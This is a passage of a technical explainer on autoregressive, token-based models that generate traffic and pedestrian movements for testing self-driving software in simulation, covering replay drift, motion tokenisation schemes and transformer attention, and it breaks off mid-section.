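# Autoregressive sequence models of traffic and pedestrians for testing self-driving vehicles in simulation

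## Why simulated tests need road users that react

Autoregressive traffic models are computer programs that generate the movements of road users (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists) one short step at a time, with each step depending on the steps before it. Developers of self-driving vehicles use them to populate the simulated streets where they test driving software before using it on real roads. Since 2023, many of the leading models have worked much like language models. A neural network takes in a map and everything that has happened in the scene so far, assigns a probability to each movement on a fixed list, draws one movement for every road user, and repeats the process from the new positions.

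Testing on real roads is slow and expensive. Because no two drives are alike, engineers also cannot put two versions of their software through exactly the same situation, as Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) note in *SimNet*, a paper on a traffic simulator from Lyft's self-driving division. Engineers can instead replay a log, a recording of real traffic that lists the position and heading of every tracked object over time, together with a map. They remove the car that made the recording and let the new software drive a simulated car, the tested vehicle, in its place, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements.

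### What goes wrong with a replay

Suppose the new software brakes slightly earlier than the recorded car did. The car behind keeps to the path and timing in the log, so it drives into the back of the tested vehicle. A real driver would have slowed down, but the simulator counts a collision, and somebody has to work out whether the software is to blame.

Bergamini and colleagues call this growing mismatch simulation drift. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the main public benchmark for simulated road users (WOSAC), also calls it "pose divergence". It defines the term as the deviation between the vehicle's logged and simulated behaviour in position, heading, speed or acceleration. Once the two diverge, replayed road users look far more aggressive than real ones because they cannot leave their recorded course.

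The effect on test results is large. Bergamini and colleagues ran one planner, the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, against replayed traffic and then against learned traffic that could brake. Rear collisions fell from 60 to 2. Front collisions stayed at 2. But replay had also been hiding a real fault. Errors of passiveness, such as failing to set off at a green light, rose from 32 under replay to 124 with reactive traffic, an increase too large for the vanished rear collisions to explain. The planner had learned to set off when the cars around it did. In a replay those cars always move off on schedule and supply the cue; in the reactive simulation they stood still and the planner went on waiting. (The learned traffic had the same bad habit, so the simulator was not blameless either.)

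In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same false collisions when they put four driving systems through 55 reconstructed scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. Across 656 paired runs, 195 replays ended in a crash that was not the tested vehicle's fault, compared with 9 runs with braking traffic. Nearly all of these replay crashes were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested vehicle, so ordinary slowing was usually enough to cause one. Crashes that were the tested vehicle's fault rose from 113 to 139 with braking traffic, a change within statistical noise. However, the scoring rule excuses any vehicle that is standing still or that a faster one hits from behind, so some of the 195 crashes could involve the kind of needless stopping that Bergamini and colleagues found.

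*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately selects 2,636 scenes in which the tested vehicle turns, shifts sideways or changes speed differently from the log, in ways that call for a response from other road users. When those road users simply replayed their logged movements, they were at fault in an average of 0.98 collisions per scene. Because the selection favours conflicts, this figure shows how badly replay handles a conflict, not how often conflicts arise.

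### Rules that give way too easily

The older alternative is to write the reactions down as rules. The best-known set is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 to study motorway congestion. It computes a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and the speed $\Delta v$ at which the gap is closing:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^{*}}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^{*}=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

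Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking. The desired gap $s^{*}$ combines a minimum distance $s_0$, a time headway $T$ and an extra allowance for when the car is closing in on the one ahead. On an empty road the last term in the square brackets vanishes and the car speeds up towards $v_0$. When the actual gap shrinks below the desired one, the acceleration turns negative and the car brakes.

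*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the planning benchmark nuPlan, in which each reactive car starts with the position and speed of a car in the log, then follows the centre line of its lane at a speed set by IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists simply repeat their logged movements because, according to the paper, their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

IDM prevents the rear-end crash, but it controls only acceleration and braking, so a car cannot use it to edge round a badly parked van or adjust its turn to let someone past. It also brakes for almost anything that appears in front of it, so a tested vehicle that cuts in aggressively will usually avoid a collision. Montali and colleagues call such road users "overly accommodating". *TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) compared IDM with real driving in twelve-second simulations. Only 1.19% of IDM's road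 users collided, but even the closest of 15 simulated runs was on average 3.03 metres from the recorded movements, compared with 0.57 metres for the paper's learned model.

The choice of traffic can also change which driving software scores higher. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones. On the benchmark's harder scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores 75.19 among IDM cars and the learned Diffusion-Planner scores 68.83. Among learned road users, PDM-Closed scores 67.33 and Diffusion-Planner 75.70. This does not settle which planner is better, because Diffusion-Planner and the new traffic are both diffusion models, which generate trajectories from random noise, and part of the gain may come from that similarity. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the four systems ranked the same in replay and reactive traffic, although the scores of systems next to each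 other in the ranking were too close to separate.

Popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA still usually control the surrounding traffic with replay and simple rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues.

### Many futures, one step at a time

Traffic has no single correct continuation. A driver waiting to turn left may take the next gap or let it pass. A simulator is therefore usually considered realistic if it draws futures from the same probability distribution as real traffic, so that each possible outcome is as likely in simulation as on the road. *Sim Agents*, the web page for the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), defines realism this way but notes that every recorded history comes with only one recorded future. WOSAC's realism score is therefore based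 on an estimate, from 32 simulator samples, of how likely the recorded behaviour is.

This definition includes bad driving. Montali and colleagues note that some real drivers are distracted, and that a simulator that suppresses every collision omits the tail of the distribution.

Each sampled continuation of a scene is called a rollout. A program can produce one in open loop or in closed loop. In open loop, it predicts the whole future once, from the recorded history, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the prediction. In closed loop, it predicts a short piece of the future, the simulator moves every road user accordingly, and the program predicts the next piece from the result, so it can respond if the tested vehicle does something unexpected in the fourth second.

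Autoregression is the natural way to build such a loop. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time and feeds each output back in as input. Language models generate text this way, one word fragment at a time. Small errors also go back in, and they can lead the model into situations unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as covariate shift.

The network is usually a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It represents each input item (a stretch of lane, a traffic light, one past movement of one cyclist) as a list of numbers, and updates these lists repeatedly by an operation called attention. For each item, the network computes a weight for every other item it may use, and mixes in their contents in proportion to the weights. The weights depend on the contents, so a crossing pedestrian can get a large weight for an approaching car and a very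 small one for a car driving away. A final step, the softmax, converts the network's scores into probabilities. During training, a mask blocks attention to later time steps so that the model cannot copy the movements it is supposed to predict.

### Splitting the scene into tested vehicle and world

Let $S_t$ stand for the positions and headings of all road users at step $t$, and $c$ for what the simulation starts from, namely the map, the traffic signals and the recorded history. The probability of a complete future of $T$ steps is then a product over steps:

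$$p(S_1,\dots,S_T\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(S_t\mid S_{<t},\,c)$$

where $S_{<t}$ means all simulated steps before $t$. This is the chain rule of probability and assumes nothing about traffic. The next step does involve an assumption. Waymo requires every entry in its challenge to split each factor in two:

$$p(S_t\mid S_{<t},c)=\pi\!\left(S_t^{\text{tested}}\mid S_{<t},c\right)\cdot q\!\left(S_t^{\text{world}}\mid S_{<t},c\right)$$

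The factor $\pi$ is the driving software, and $q$ is the traffic model, which moves everyone else. Both receive the same past, but neither receives the other's choice for the current step. At ten steps a second, this matters little. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, make the same kind of assumption for half-second steps and point out that a driver generally needs at least 500 milliseconds to lift off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes. Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023), in *Trajeglish*, avoid the assumption. Their $q$ also receives the movement the tested vehicle has just chosen, which the chain rule permits. They argue that logged movements do show some coordination within a step, for instance because the data seldom include eye contact and turn signals.

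The split is useful in practice because the driving software appears only in $\pi$. The traffic model $q$ depends on where the tested vehicle has been, regardless of which program drove it there. Engineers can therefore replace one release of the software with the next without changing or retraining $q$. Waymo gives this as its reason for the rule. A model that generates all eight seconds for everyone at once doesn't allow this replacement, because it generates the tested vehicle's path jointly with everyone else's.

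Even when the formula allows the tested vehicle's controller to be swapped, the simulated road users may still respond badly to the new one. WOSAC does not test this, because entrants supply both factors and so control the tested vehicle as well as the traffic around it. Zhang and colleagues did test it. When SMART, a model that chooses movements from a list, drove every vehicle, road users caused 0.0125 collisions with the tested vehicle per scene. When the tested vehicle followed an outside trajectory instead, the count rose to 0.1419, and two related models gave nearly the same result. This is still about a seventh of the count under replay. The elevenfold rise has two causes, which the experiment does not separate. The model could no longer coordinate both sides, and the outside trajectories were chosen to cause conflict.

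### The Waymo recordings

Most of these models learn from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), which is also the main dataset the field uses to compare them. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) released it in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, with 574 hours of driving from six cities in the United States. They searched a far larger body of recordings for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters, and cut out 20-second segments around them. Software then tracked every object. Because it ran after the drive, it could use later parts of the recording as well as earlier ones, so it tracked objects more accurately than a car can on the road. The maps contain lane centres and boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps, along with the state of the traffic lights. About 57% of the scenes include a pedestrian and 16% a cyclist.

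For WOSAC, Montali and colleagues use windows of just over nine seconds: 486,995 for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. In each window, the model receives 1.1 seconds of history and must generate the next 8 seconds, at 10 steps a second, for up to 128 road users. The windows overlap so heavily that the training windows alone total about 1,230 hours, more than twice the length of the recordings they come from. Although Ettinger and colleagues selected for interaction, crashes and near misses remain scarce, which limits what any model can learn about them from this source.

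The simulations described here represent road users as boxes with a position, a size and a heading, like those a vehicle's perception software passes to its planner. Suo and colleagues divide simulation into three jobs: laying out the scene, moving the road users, and rendering what the sensors would pick up. Autoregressive traffic models do the second. A test that uses positions alone checks the software's decisions but not whether it would have detected a cyclist. Simulating camera images or lidar (distance measurement by laser) is a separate problem with its own errors. The system by Li and colleagues both moves the road users and renders the sensor data, and it has to flag when the tested vehicle has strayed too far from the recorded route for the rendered images to be trustworthy.

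### From forecasting to motion tokens

Learning to simulate traffic from recordings grew out of motion forecasting, in which a self-driving vehicle predicts where others will go over the next few seconds. Some forecasting models were already autoregressive by 2019. They mostly represented uncertainty through latent variables, random numbers that stand for whatever the data do not show, such as a driver's intention. Forecasting models tended to perform poorly as simulators. Suo and colleagues tried three of them in twelve-second simulations, and between 2.9% and 11% of the road users collided, more than under IDM. Their own model, TrafficSim, also used latent variables but was trained on its own simulated futures, and its collision rate was 0.5%. SimNet, from the same year, used a simpler method, a network that takes a picture of the scene from above and outputs one steering angle and one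 speed for each road user.

Predicting a single value for each road user works poorly when several different futures are plausible. If a road user could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may predict a path through the middle. A model that predicts probabilities for discrete choices avoids this, because it can give each side a probability of one half and then draw one. In September 2023, Seff and colleagues at Waymo applied this idea to forecasting with a transformer called MotionLM. They cut trajectories into motion tokens, which are entries in a finite list of short movements, and trained the transformer to maximise the probability of the next token, as in language modelling. MotionLM used no latent variables and took first place in WOMD's contest for forecasting two interacting road users.

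In December 2023, Philion and colleagues applied tokens to simulation with Trajeglish, a model that controls every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in the scene. Its tokens came from a list of 384 movements, each covering a tenth of a second, compared with MotionLM's 169 movements of half a second each. Trajeglish was the first entry of this kind in WOSAC. It beat the previous best realism score by 3.3%, and most of the gain came from the measures of how road users interact.

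## Turning movement into tokens

Trajeglish represents each tenth of a second of driving, cycling and walking in the Waymo recordings with one of 384 movements. The recorded movements vary continuously, so a car may advance 1.00 metre in one step and 1.004 metres in the next. Rounding them to entries in a list loses information, but model builders accept this because a list makes it easy for a network to represent uncertainty about what a road user will do.

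### Why choose from a list

A network that predicts positions directly usually describes its uncertainty with a mixture of bell curves, known as a Gaussian mixture:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\,\mu_k(x),\Sigma_k(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the scene so far and $y$ is the road user's next position. For each of the $K$ curves, the network outputs a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\Sigma_k$. Three curves could describe a junction where half of all drivers stop, a third go straight on and the rest turn. But the designers must fix $K$ before training, and every curve has the same smooth shape. That shape fits waiting cars badly because they stay exactly where they are, while a bell curve always puts some probability on rolling slightly forwards or backwards. Philion and colleagues doubted that mixtures of Gaussian curves, or of the more sharply peaked Laplace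 curves, are flexible enough for traffic.

With tokens, the network outputs one score $z_i$ for each entry in the list, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(a=i\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The token probabilities can form any pattern. For example, the model can give high probability to one token for standing still, a group of tokens for going straight and another group for turning, and almost none to the tokens in between. The model is trained as a classifier, where the correct answer is the token closest to the road user's actual movement.

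This freedom matters more when the steps are longer. In a tenth of a second, a car at 10 metres per second can neither stop nor turn. Its possible next positions lie within a few centimetres of each other, and the paths of a stopping car and a turning car become distinct only after many draws. Over half a second or more, the possible positions spread out, and a single bell curve fits them less well.

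### Building the list with k-disks

Building a good list requires a measure of how far apart two movements are. Philion and colleagues draw the road user's rectangular outline at the end of each movement and average the distances between matching corners. This corner distance reflects both position and heading, and it gives heading more weight for long vehicles. A heading error of one degree shifts the corners of a 12-metre bus by about 11 centimetres and those of a pedestrian by less than 1 centimetre.

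Their algorithm, k-disks, then works as follows:

1. Collect a large number of movements from the logs, each lasting a tenth of a second, and express each one relative to the road user's position and heading at its start.
2. Pick one at random and add it to the vocabulary.
3. Delete every movement within 3.5 centimetres of the pick, measured by corner distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary holds 384 movements.

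Because of the first step, a single token for "one metre straight ahead" serves cars driving in any direction. Standing still and driving straight are so common that a plain random draw would fill the list with near copies of them. The third step prevents this by discarding all movements within a small distance of each one picked. For this step the algorithm treats every road user as a one-metre square, so two tokens that end at the same spot must differ in heading by almost three degrees. The result depends on chance, so Philion and colleagues ran the algorithm repeatedly and kept the list with the smallest error. Some tokens in the finished list still occur far more often than others, much like words.

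### Why errors do not pile up

Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 metres per second, covering one metre in each step, and the two nearest tokens move it 0.98 and 1.03 metres. The first token is closer, so the tokenised car ends the first step 2 centimetres behind the real one. In the second step, the algorithm measures the movement from the tokenised position, 0.98 metres, to the real car's next position, 2.00 metres. The gap is 1.02 metres, so the longer token now fits better.

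| Step | Real position (m) | Movement needed (m) | Token chosen (m) | Tokenised position (m) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −2 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 2.01 | +1 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.99 | −1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 4.02 | +2 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 5.00 | 0 |

If we measured from the real position instead, the needed movement would always be 1.00 metre, so we would always choose the 0.98 token. Played back over eight seconds, those 80 tokens would leave the car 1.6 metres short. Errors in heading would be even worse, because a lasting error of one degree puts a car 1.4 metres to the side after 80 metres.

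In symbols, let $x_t$ be the real position, $\hat x_t$ the tokenised one and $a_t$ the chosen token. Then

$$\hat x_t-x_t=a_t-(x_t-\hat x_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side is the mismatch from the latest choice alone, because each new token is also chosen to correct earlier errors. This works as long as the list contains a token close to the movement needed. If a car travelled farther in each step than the longest token, its tokenized path would fall further behind at every step.

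Philion and colleagues compared k-disks with three other ways of building a list. The first was a regular grid over forward movement, sideways movement and heading. The second was a grid over position only, with each cell given the heading of a matching recorded movement. The third was k-means, a standard method that groups similar data points and uses the centre of each group. The table gives the average corner distance between real and tokenised paths, in centimetres.

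| Tokens in the list | k-disks | k-means | Grid without heading | Grid with heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.66 | 14.49 | 9.35 | 20.50 |
| 256 | 1.46 | 8.17 | 8.71 | 16.84 |
| 384 | 1.18 | 6.13 | 5.93 | 14.09 |
| 512 | 1.02 | 5.65 | 4.74 | 12.59 |

The grids spread their entries evenly over common and rare movements. With eight values for forward movement between −0.3 and 3.5 metres, neighbouring entries are 54 centimetres apart, so a car at constant speed alternates between steps that are too long and too short. K-means grouped movements by position and ignored heading. It matched more paths to within 2 centimetres than k-disks did, but it matched some poorly, whereas k-disks kept nearly every path within 6 centimetres. A list of 384 entries was also long enough that tokenising the logs did not create false collisions.

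Tokenising preserves position better than speed and acceleration. In the example above, the car drove steadily, but its tokenised copy alternates between steps of 0.98 and 1.03 metres. Its speed therefore changes by half a metre per second within a tenth of a second, an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, as large as in hard braking. In WOSAC, Trajeglish scored worse than earlier models on speed and acceleration. Philion and colleagues trained a second small network to smooth the headings. This cut the heading error of tokenised logs from 0.58 to 0.33 degrees but raised the movement score only slightly, from 0.396 to 0.407.

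### Other ways to make the list

Seff and colleagues define MotionLM's tokens by a fixed rule, without using an algorithm to search the data. They describe each half-second movement by its displacement along two axes, from −18 to 18 metres, and divide each axis into 128 bins about 28 centimetres wide. Combining the two axes directly would give 16,384 tokens. But vehicles seldom change speed abruptly, so each token encodes only the change from the previous displacement, with zero meaning no change. Thirteen values per axis are then enough, which gives the vocabulary of 169 tokens (13 × 13).

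The list is small and simple but coarse. A change of one bin between half-second steps corresponds to an acceleration of about 1.1 metres per second squared, so gentler changes of speed appear only as an occasional jump. The tokens also leave out heading, which one has to infer from the path. That is enough for a forecasting contest but awkward for a simulator, which needs a heading even for a car that is barely moving. Seff and colleagues suspect that coarseness also helps, because it keeps fine detail from the network and so may give small errors in the network's output less chance to build up.

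KiGRAS, a 2024 model by Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues, uses control actions as its tokens. The network chooses how a road user accelerates and turns, and equations of motion work out where that takes it. Every path it generates therefore obeys those equations, and a car cannot slide sideways. The equations suit cars better than pedestrians, who can. According to the comparison by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UniMM*, KiGRAS has 3,969 options per choice and only 0.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), yet scored 0.7597 for realism under WOSAC's 2024 rules. SMART, with ten times as many parameters, scored 0.7591. (Waymo has revised the formula several times, so realism scores are comparable only within one version.)

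SMART itself keeps k-disks but stretches each token to half a second. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SMART*, give vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate vocabularies, with 1,024 tokens each in the standard version. They match each token from the previous tokenised position, as Trajeglish does, and call this rolling matching. (Both models also add noise to the tokens in training to make the network more tolerant of its own errors.)

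Wu and colleagues also tried learning the vocabulary with a VQ-VAE, a neural network that learns to compress movements into codes and reconstruct them. When trained and tested on Waymo recordings, the version with learned codes scored 0.810 on interaction, slightly better than the 0.803 for k-disks. When trained on nuPlan recordings and tested on Waymo's, it scored 0.687, compared with 0.785 for k-disks. Wu and colleagues think the VQ-VAE had memorised its training data.

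Tokenising the map led to a similar trade-off. SMART cuts roads into pieces of at most 5 metres and matches each one to a list of 1,024 standard shapes. This lowered the interaction score from 0.827 to 0.807 when training and test recordings both came from Waymo, perhaps because the shapes lose fine detail. When the model was trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo, tokenising raised the score from 0.593 to 0.696. Using standard shapes seems to remove some of the quirks that separate one dataset from another.

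A list of half-second movements must cover a much wider range than a list of tenth-of-a-second movements. In half a second, a fast car may travel 15 metres or more, and paths differ in shape as well as in where they end. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TrajTok*, find several faults in k-disks at this length. It can pick only recorded movements, so it misses any that are absent from the dataset. Its left and right turns do not mirror each other. It can also turn a tracking error into a token, such as an end point too far behind the car for any vehicle to reach in half a second.

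TrajTok mirrors every recorded movement so that left and right match, then sorts the end points into a grid, whose cells measure 10 by 5 centimetres for vehicles. It drops occupied cells that have few occupied neighbours, because they probably contain noise, and adds empty cells surrounded by occupied ones, because they are probably gaps in the data. Each cell in the resulting grid becomes one token, which is the average of the recorded movements that end there or, for an added cell, a smooth curve to its centre. This gives 8,040 tokens for vehicles and roughly 3,000 each for pedestrians and cyclists.

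In tests on part of the training data, k-disks reached its best realism score, 0.745, with 2,048 tokens per class and did worse with 3,072. TrajTok scored 0.753 with a vehicle list of about the same size, 0.758 with 8,040 tokens, and 0.755 with 12,057. A finer list describes each path more exactly but leaves fewer training examples per token, so reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to the best size.

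TrajTok came second in the 2025 challenge with 0.7852, against 0.7814 for a SMART entry that used k-disks. Some of that gain may come from another change that Zhang and colleagues made, to the label smoothing used in training. Ordinary label smoothing sets aside a small share of the target probability, here a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the wrong tokens. They gave more of it to tokens close to the right one, in inverse proportion to the squared distance, so training penalizes the network less for choosing a token a few centimetres off than for choosing one that sends the car into the next lane.

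### Longer tokens and slower reactions

For eight seconds of traffic with 128 road users, a model needs 10,240 tokens if each covers a tenth of a second, and 2,048 if each covers half a second. Computation can grow faster than the number of tokens. If every token attended to every other, the network would process about 105 million pairs in the first case and 4.2 million in the second. Philion and colleagues limited the computation by training the version they entered in WOSAC on 24 road users and 32 steps at a time, or 768 tokens, and sliding this window through the scene.

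Once a simulated driver chooses a half-second token, it can't change its movement until the token ends. At 10 metres per second, its car covers 5 metres before the next choice. If the tested vehicle brakes just after the car behind has chosen, that car carries on as planned for almost half a second. Seff and colleagues justify the interval by human reaction time, but the match is loose. A human driver's delay begins when the car in front brakes, whereas a simulated driver responds at its next scheduled choice, which could come almost immediately or up to half a second later. Some simulated drivers therefore react faster than any human could.

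Seff and colleagues also varied how often two road users could respond to each other's movements during an eight-second forecast. When they could respond only at the start, no forecast came close to the recording in 51.1% of scenes, compared with 49.4% when they could respond twice a second. Most of the improvement had already appeared at once a second, and the further gain at twice a second was about as large as the variation between separately trained copies of the model. The researchers did not test faster rates.

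Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *BehaviorGPT* that long steps also help in training. At ten steps a second, a network can predict the next movement well by repeating the last one, without learning about the junction ahead or the cyclist alongside. BehaviorGPT instead generates patches, blocks of several consecutive positions. Its realism score rose from 0.678 with one-step patches to 0.727 with five steps and 0.734 with ten steps, a full second, while the distance between the recording and the closest rollout fell from 2.38 to 1.52 metres.

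A model can predict a long patch and carry out only part of it. Zhou and colleagues had the version with one-second patches discard part of each patch and predict again. Predicting twice a second raised the score from 0.741 to 0.747, and this version won the 2024 challenge. Predicting five times a second lowered the score to 0.734, perhaps because road users kept switching between plans. Outside software controlled no road users in this experiment or in Seff and colleagues', so neither measures how well the traffic copes when a tested vehicle brakes without warning, which is when a late reaction would do the most harm.

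### Continuous outputs catch up

For each patch, BehaviorGPT selects one of 16 modes, each a continuous distribution over positions, speeds and headings, so its patches do not come from a finite list. This approach put it ahead of most rivals in 2024 but behind SMART and KiGRAS, a result that seemed to support the case for tokens.

Lin and colleagues point out that the two kinds of model have the same mathematical form. A token model is a mixture too, with thousands of components, each of which is one fixed movement with no spread at all. This allowed them to change one ingredient at a time. They gave a network 2,048 standard half-second movements to choose from. In one version the choice was final; in the other, the network could then adjust the chosen movement continuously. They trained each version in two ways: on the recorded history, and on a history put together from matched movements,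 as in the worked example above. The realism scores, measured on 150 scenes, were:

| | Trained on recorded history | Trained on matched history |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | 0.667 | 0.759 |
| Tokens with continuous adjustment | 0.736 | 0.767 |

For fixed tokens, changing the kind of history made far more difference than adding the continuous adjustment did once the history was matched. The car in the worked example shows why. A network trained on recorded history is trained only on cars that are exactly where real drivers put them. In simulation, rounding in its own movements soon leaves a car slightly out of place, and the network has not learned how to correct this. With rolling matching, the training data contain many cars that are 2 centimetres behind or ahead, each paired with the movement that brings it back. Designers of token models adopted the procedure to limit rounding error,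 but it also trained their networks to recover from small mistakes. Earlier continuous models mostly lacked this training.

Once continuous models had the same kind of training as fixed-token models, they performed about as well. On Waymo's full test set, under the 2024 rules, the fixed-token version scored 0.7621 and a model with only six freely placed continuous components scored 0.7628, so Philion and colleagues seem to have been too pessimistic about such mixtures. The best version scored 0.7684. It chooses from the list of 2,048, adjusts the result, and predicts four seconds ahead but carries out only the first half second.

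Tokens remain convenient because a matched history can be built from a fixed list just by looking up the nearest entry. A continuous model strictly has to run its own network to produce that history, which raised training time from about 11 hours to 43. Lin and colleagues avoided most of this extra time by building the history from the unadjusted list entries, with no loss of realism. Their entry in the 2025 challenge scored 0.7829, slightly less than TrajTok's 0.7852 with fixed tokens. Both continuous adjustment and a longer, better-built list can therefore recover the precision that a short list loses.

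## Predicting every road user's next move with a transformer

At every step, a transformer gives each token in the vocabulary a probability based on the road, the surrounding traffic and the road user's past movements. SMART, for example, does this with tokens that each cover half a second.

### One step through SMART

Suppose a simulated car is approaching a junction behind a van, with a cyclist alongside. To predict their next moves, SMART starts with the map, which it stores as pieces of road up to 5 metres long. In the version that Wu and colleagues entered in WOSAC, each piece is represented by a list of 128 numbers. The network updates each list with information from other pieces within 10 metres, so the list can reflect, for example, that the lane is about to split. The map needs to be processed only once per scene because the roads don't change.

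During training, the map network also has to predict each road piece from the pieces that lead up to it. This extra task helped mainly on unfamiliar maps. Among versions trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo recordings, the two trained with the task scored 0.780 and 0.785 on interaction, and the best version without it scored 0.750. The task made little difference when the training and test recordings both came from Waymo.

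The car's latest movement also becomes a list of 128 numbers. The network updates this list with three kinds of attention:

- to the car's own earlier tokens, which show whether it has been slowing down;
- to road pieces within 50 metres, which show where it can go;
- to other road users within 50 metres, here the van and the cyclist.

For the other road users, the network uses only their tokens from the same moment. The cyclist's earlier movements still affect the prediction, because the cyclist's list already contains information about them.

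The network applies all three kinds of attention six times, so information can travel in stages. In one round, the van's list picks up information about a pedestrian ahead of it. In the next, that information reaches the car behind the van, even if the pedestrian is more than 50 metres from the car.

Attention between road users matters a great deal for realistic collision behaviour. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from BehaviorGPT, which uses the same three kinds of attention, the model's score on this measure fell from 0.941 to 0.699.

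After the last round, a small network and a softmax convert the car's list into a probability for each of the 1,024 vehicle tokens. SMART then draws one of the five most probable tokens. It does the same for every other road user, moves them all, and recalculates which ones are within 50 metres of each other. Repeating these steps 16 times produces eight seconds of traffic.

To put a tested vehicle into this loop, engineers replace its sampled tokens with tokens for the movements its own software has chosen. *INTERACT* (2026) describes a planner that does this with each candidate path, using SMART for forecasting. The planner converts the path into tokens and inserts them one step at a time, and SMART samples the other road users' responses.

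### What the network learns from

The loss that trains SMART to predict the next token is called cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\!\left(a^{n}_{t+1}\mid A_{\le t},\,M\right)$$

Here $a^{n}_{t+1}$ is the token that matches road user $n$'s next recorded movement, $A_{\le t}$ is everyone's tokens so far, $M$ is the map, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The right token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 50%, and 4.61 if the network gives it 1%.

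Because a mask hides later time steps, one pass through the network can produce predictions for every moment in a recording. A nine-second recording contains 18 half-second tokens, which gives 17 predictions for each road user. Zhou and colleagues point out that many earlier simulators divided each recording into a history and a future at a single point, and so learned from only one split at a time.

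During training, the network is always given the logged past, even if it would have predicted something else. This practice, called teacher forcing, makes training stable and avoids sampling, but leaves the network vulnerable to covariate shift.

### Describing where things are

A car 20 metres ahead should have the same effect on a driver whether the street runs north or east. Traffic models can achieve this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much memory and computation they need.

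Trajeglish describes the whole scene in one shared coordinate frame, which saves computation because the network processes each item only once. But rotating the scene by 90 degrees changes all the coordinates and may change the predictions too, so the network has to learn from examples that rotation makes no difference. To help with this, Philion and colleagues centre each training example on a randomly chosen road user, so the network trains on streets at many different angles.

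MotionLM describes the scene separately from each road user's point of view, so rotating the whole scene doesn't change the descriptions. However, a scene with 128 road users needs 128 descriptions. *DRoPE* (2025), a paper on position encoding, notes that needing so many makes such models hard to run in real time.

SMART and BehaviorGPT use relative position encoding, which describes each pair of items. For a car and a cyclist, BehaviorGPT computes the distance between them, the direction of the cyclist as measured from the car's heading, and the differences in heading, height and time. A small network turns these into a list of numbers $r_{ij}$, which enters the attention score:

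$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot\left(k_j+r_{ij}\right)}{\sqrt d}$$

*Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for the score in models of this type. The network computes a list of numbers $q_i$ from the item it is updating and a list $k_j$ from the item it may draw on, and $d$ is the length of each list. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights. Rotating or shifting the whole scene leaves every $r_{ij}$ unchanged, so the predictions stay the same.

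However, the network needs a separate $r_{ij}$ for every pair. With 128 road users there are 16,384 ordered pairs at each time step, and doubling the number of road users quadruples the number of pairs. This is why SMART limits attention to 50 metres and BehaviorGPT limits it to the 32 nearest neighbours. SMART's limit can matter when cars are moving fast. If two cars approach each other at 15 metres per second each, SMART connects them directly only in the last 1.7 seconds before they meet.

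The pair terms also rule out FlashAttention, a fast, memory-saving way to compute standard attention. Trajeglish has no pair terms, so it can use FlashAttention. Together with lower-precision arithmetic, this raised Trajeglish's training speed from 8,900 to 23,000 steps an hour.

Xu and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Waabi, found a way to keep the benefit of relative positions without storing a table of pairs. One part of it relies on a simple identity for two positions $p_i$ and $p_j$:

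$$-\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2=2\,p_i\cdot p_j-\lVert p_i\rVert^2-\lVert p_j\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of two short lists, one computed from $p_i$ alone and the other from $p_j$ alone. Standard attention already takes dot products, so it can give nearby items more weight with no extra table. Their model, DriveGATr, represents position and heading with eight numbers and uses only operations whose results rotate and shift with the scene. On Waymo's recordings, it was about as realistic as the leading models while using less computation. Xu and colleagues add that building in this symmetry helps less as training data grows, but that the advantage would disappear only with far more data than any public driving dataset contains.

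### Choosing at once or in turn

SMART, MotionLM and BehaviorGPT draw everyone's next token at the same time. Each draw depends on the past but not on the other draws:

$$p(A_t\mid A_{<t},M)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p\!\left(a_t^n\mid A_{<t},M\right)$$

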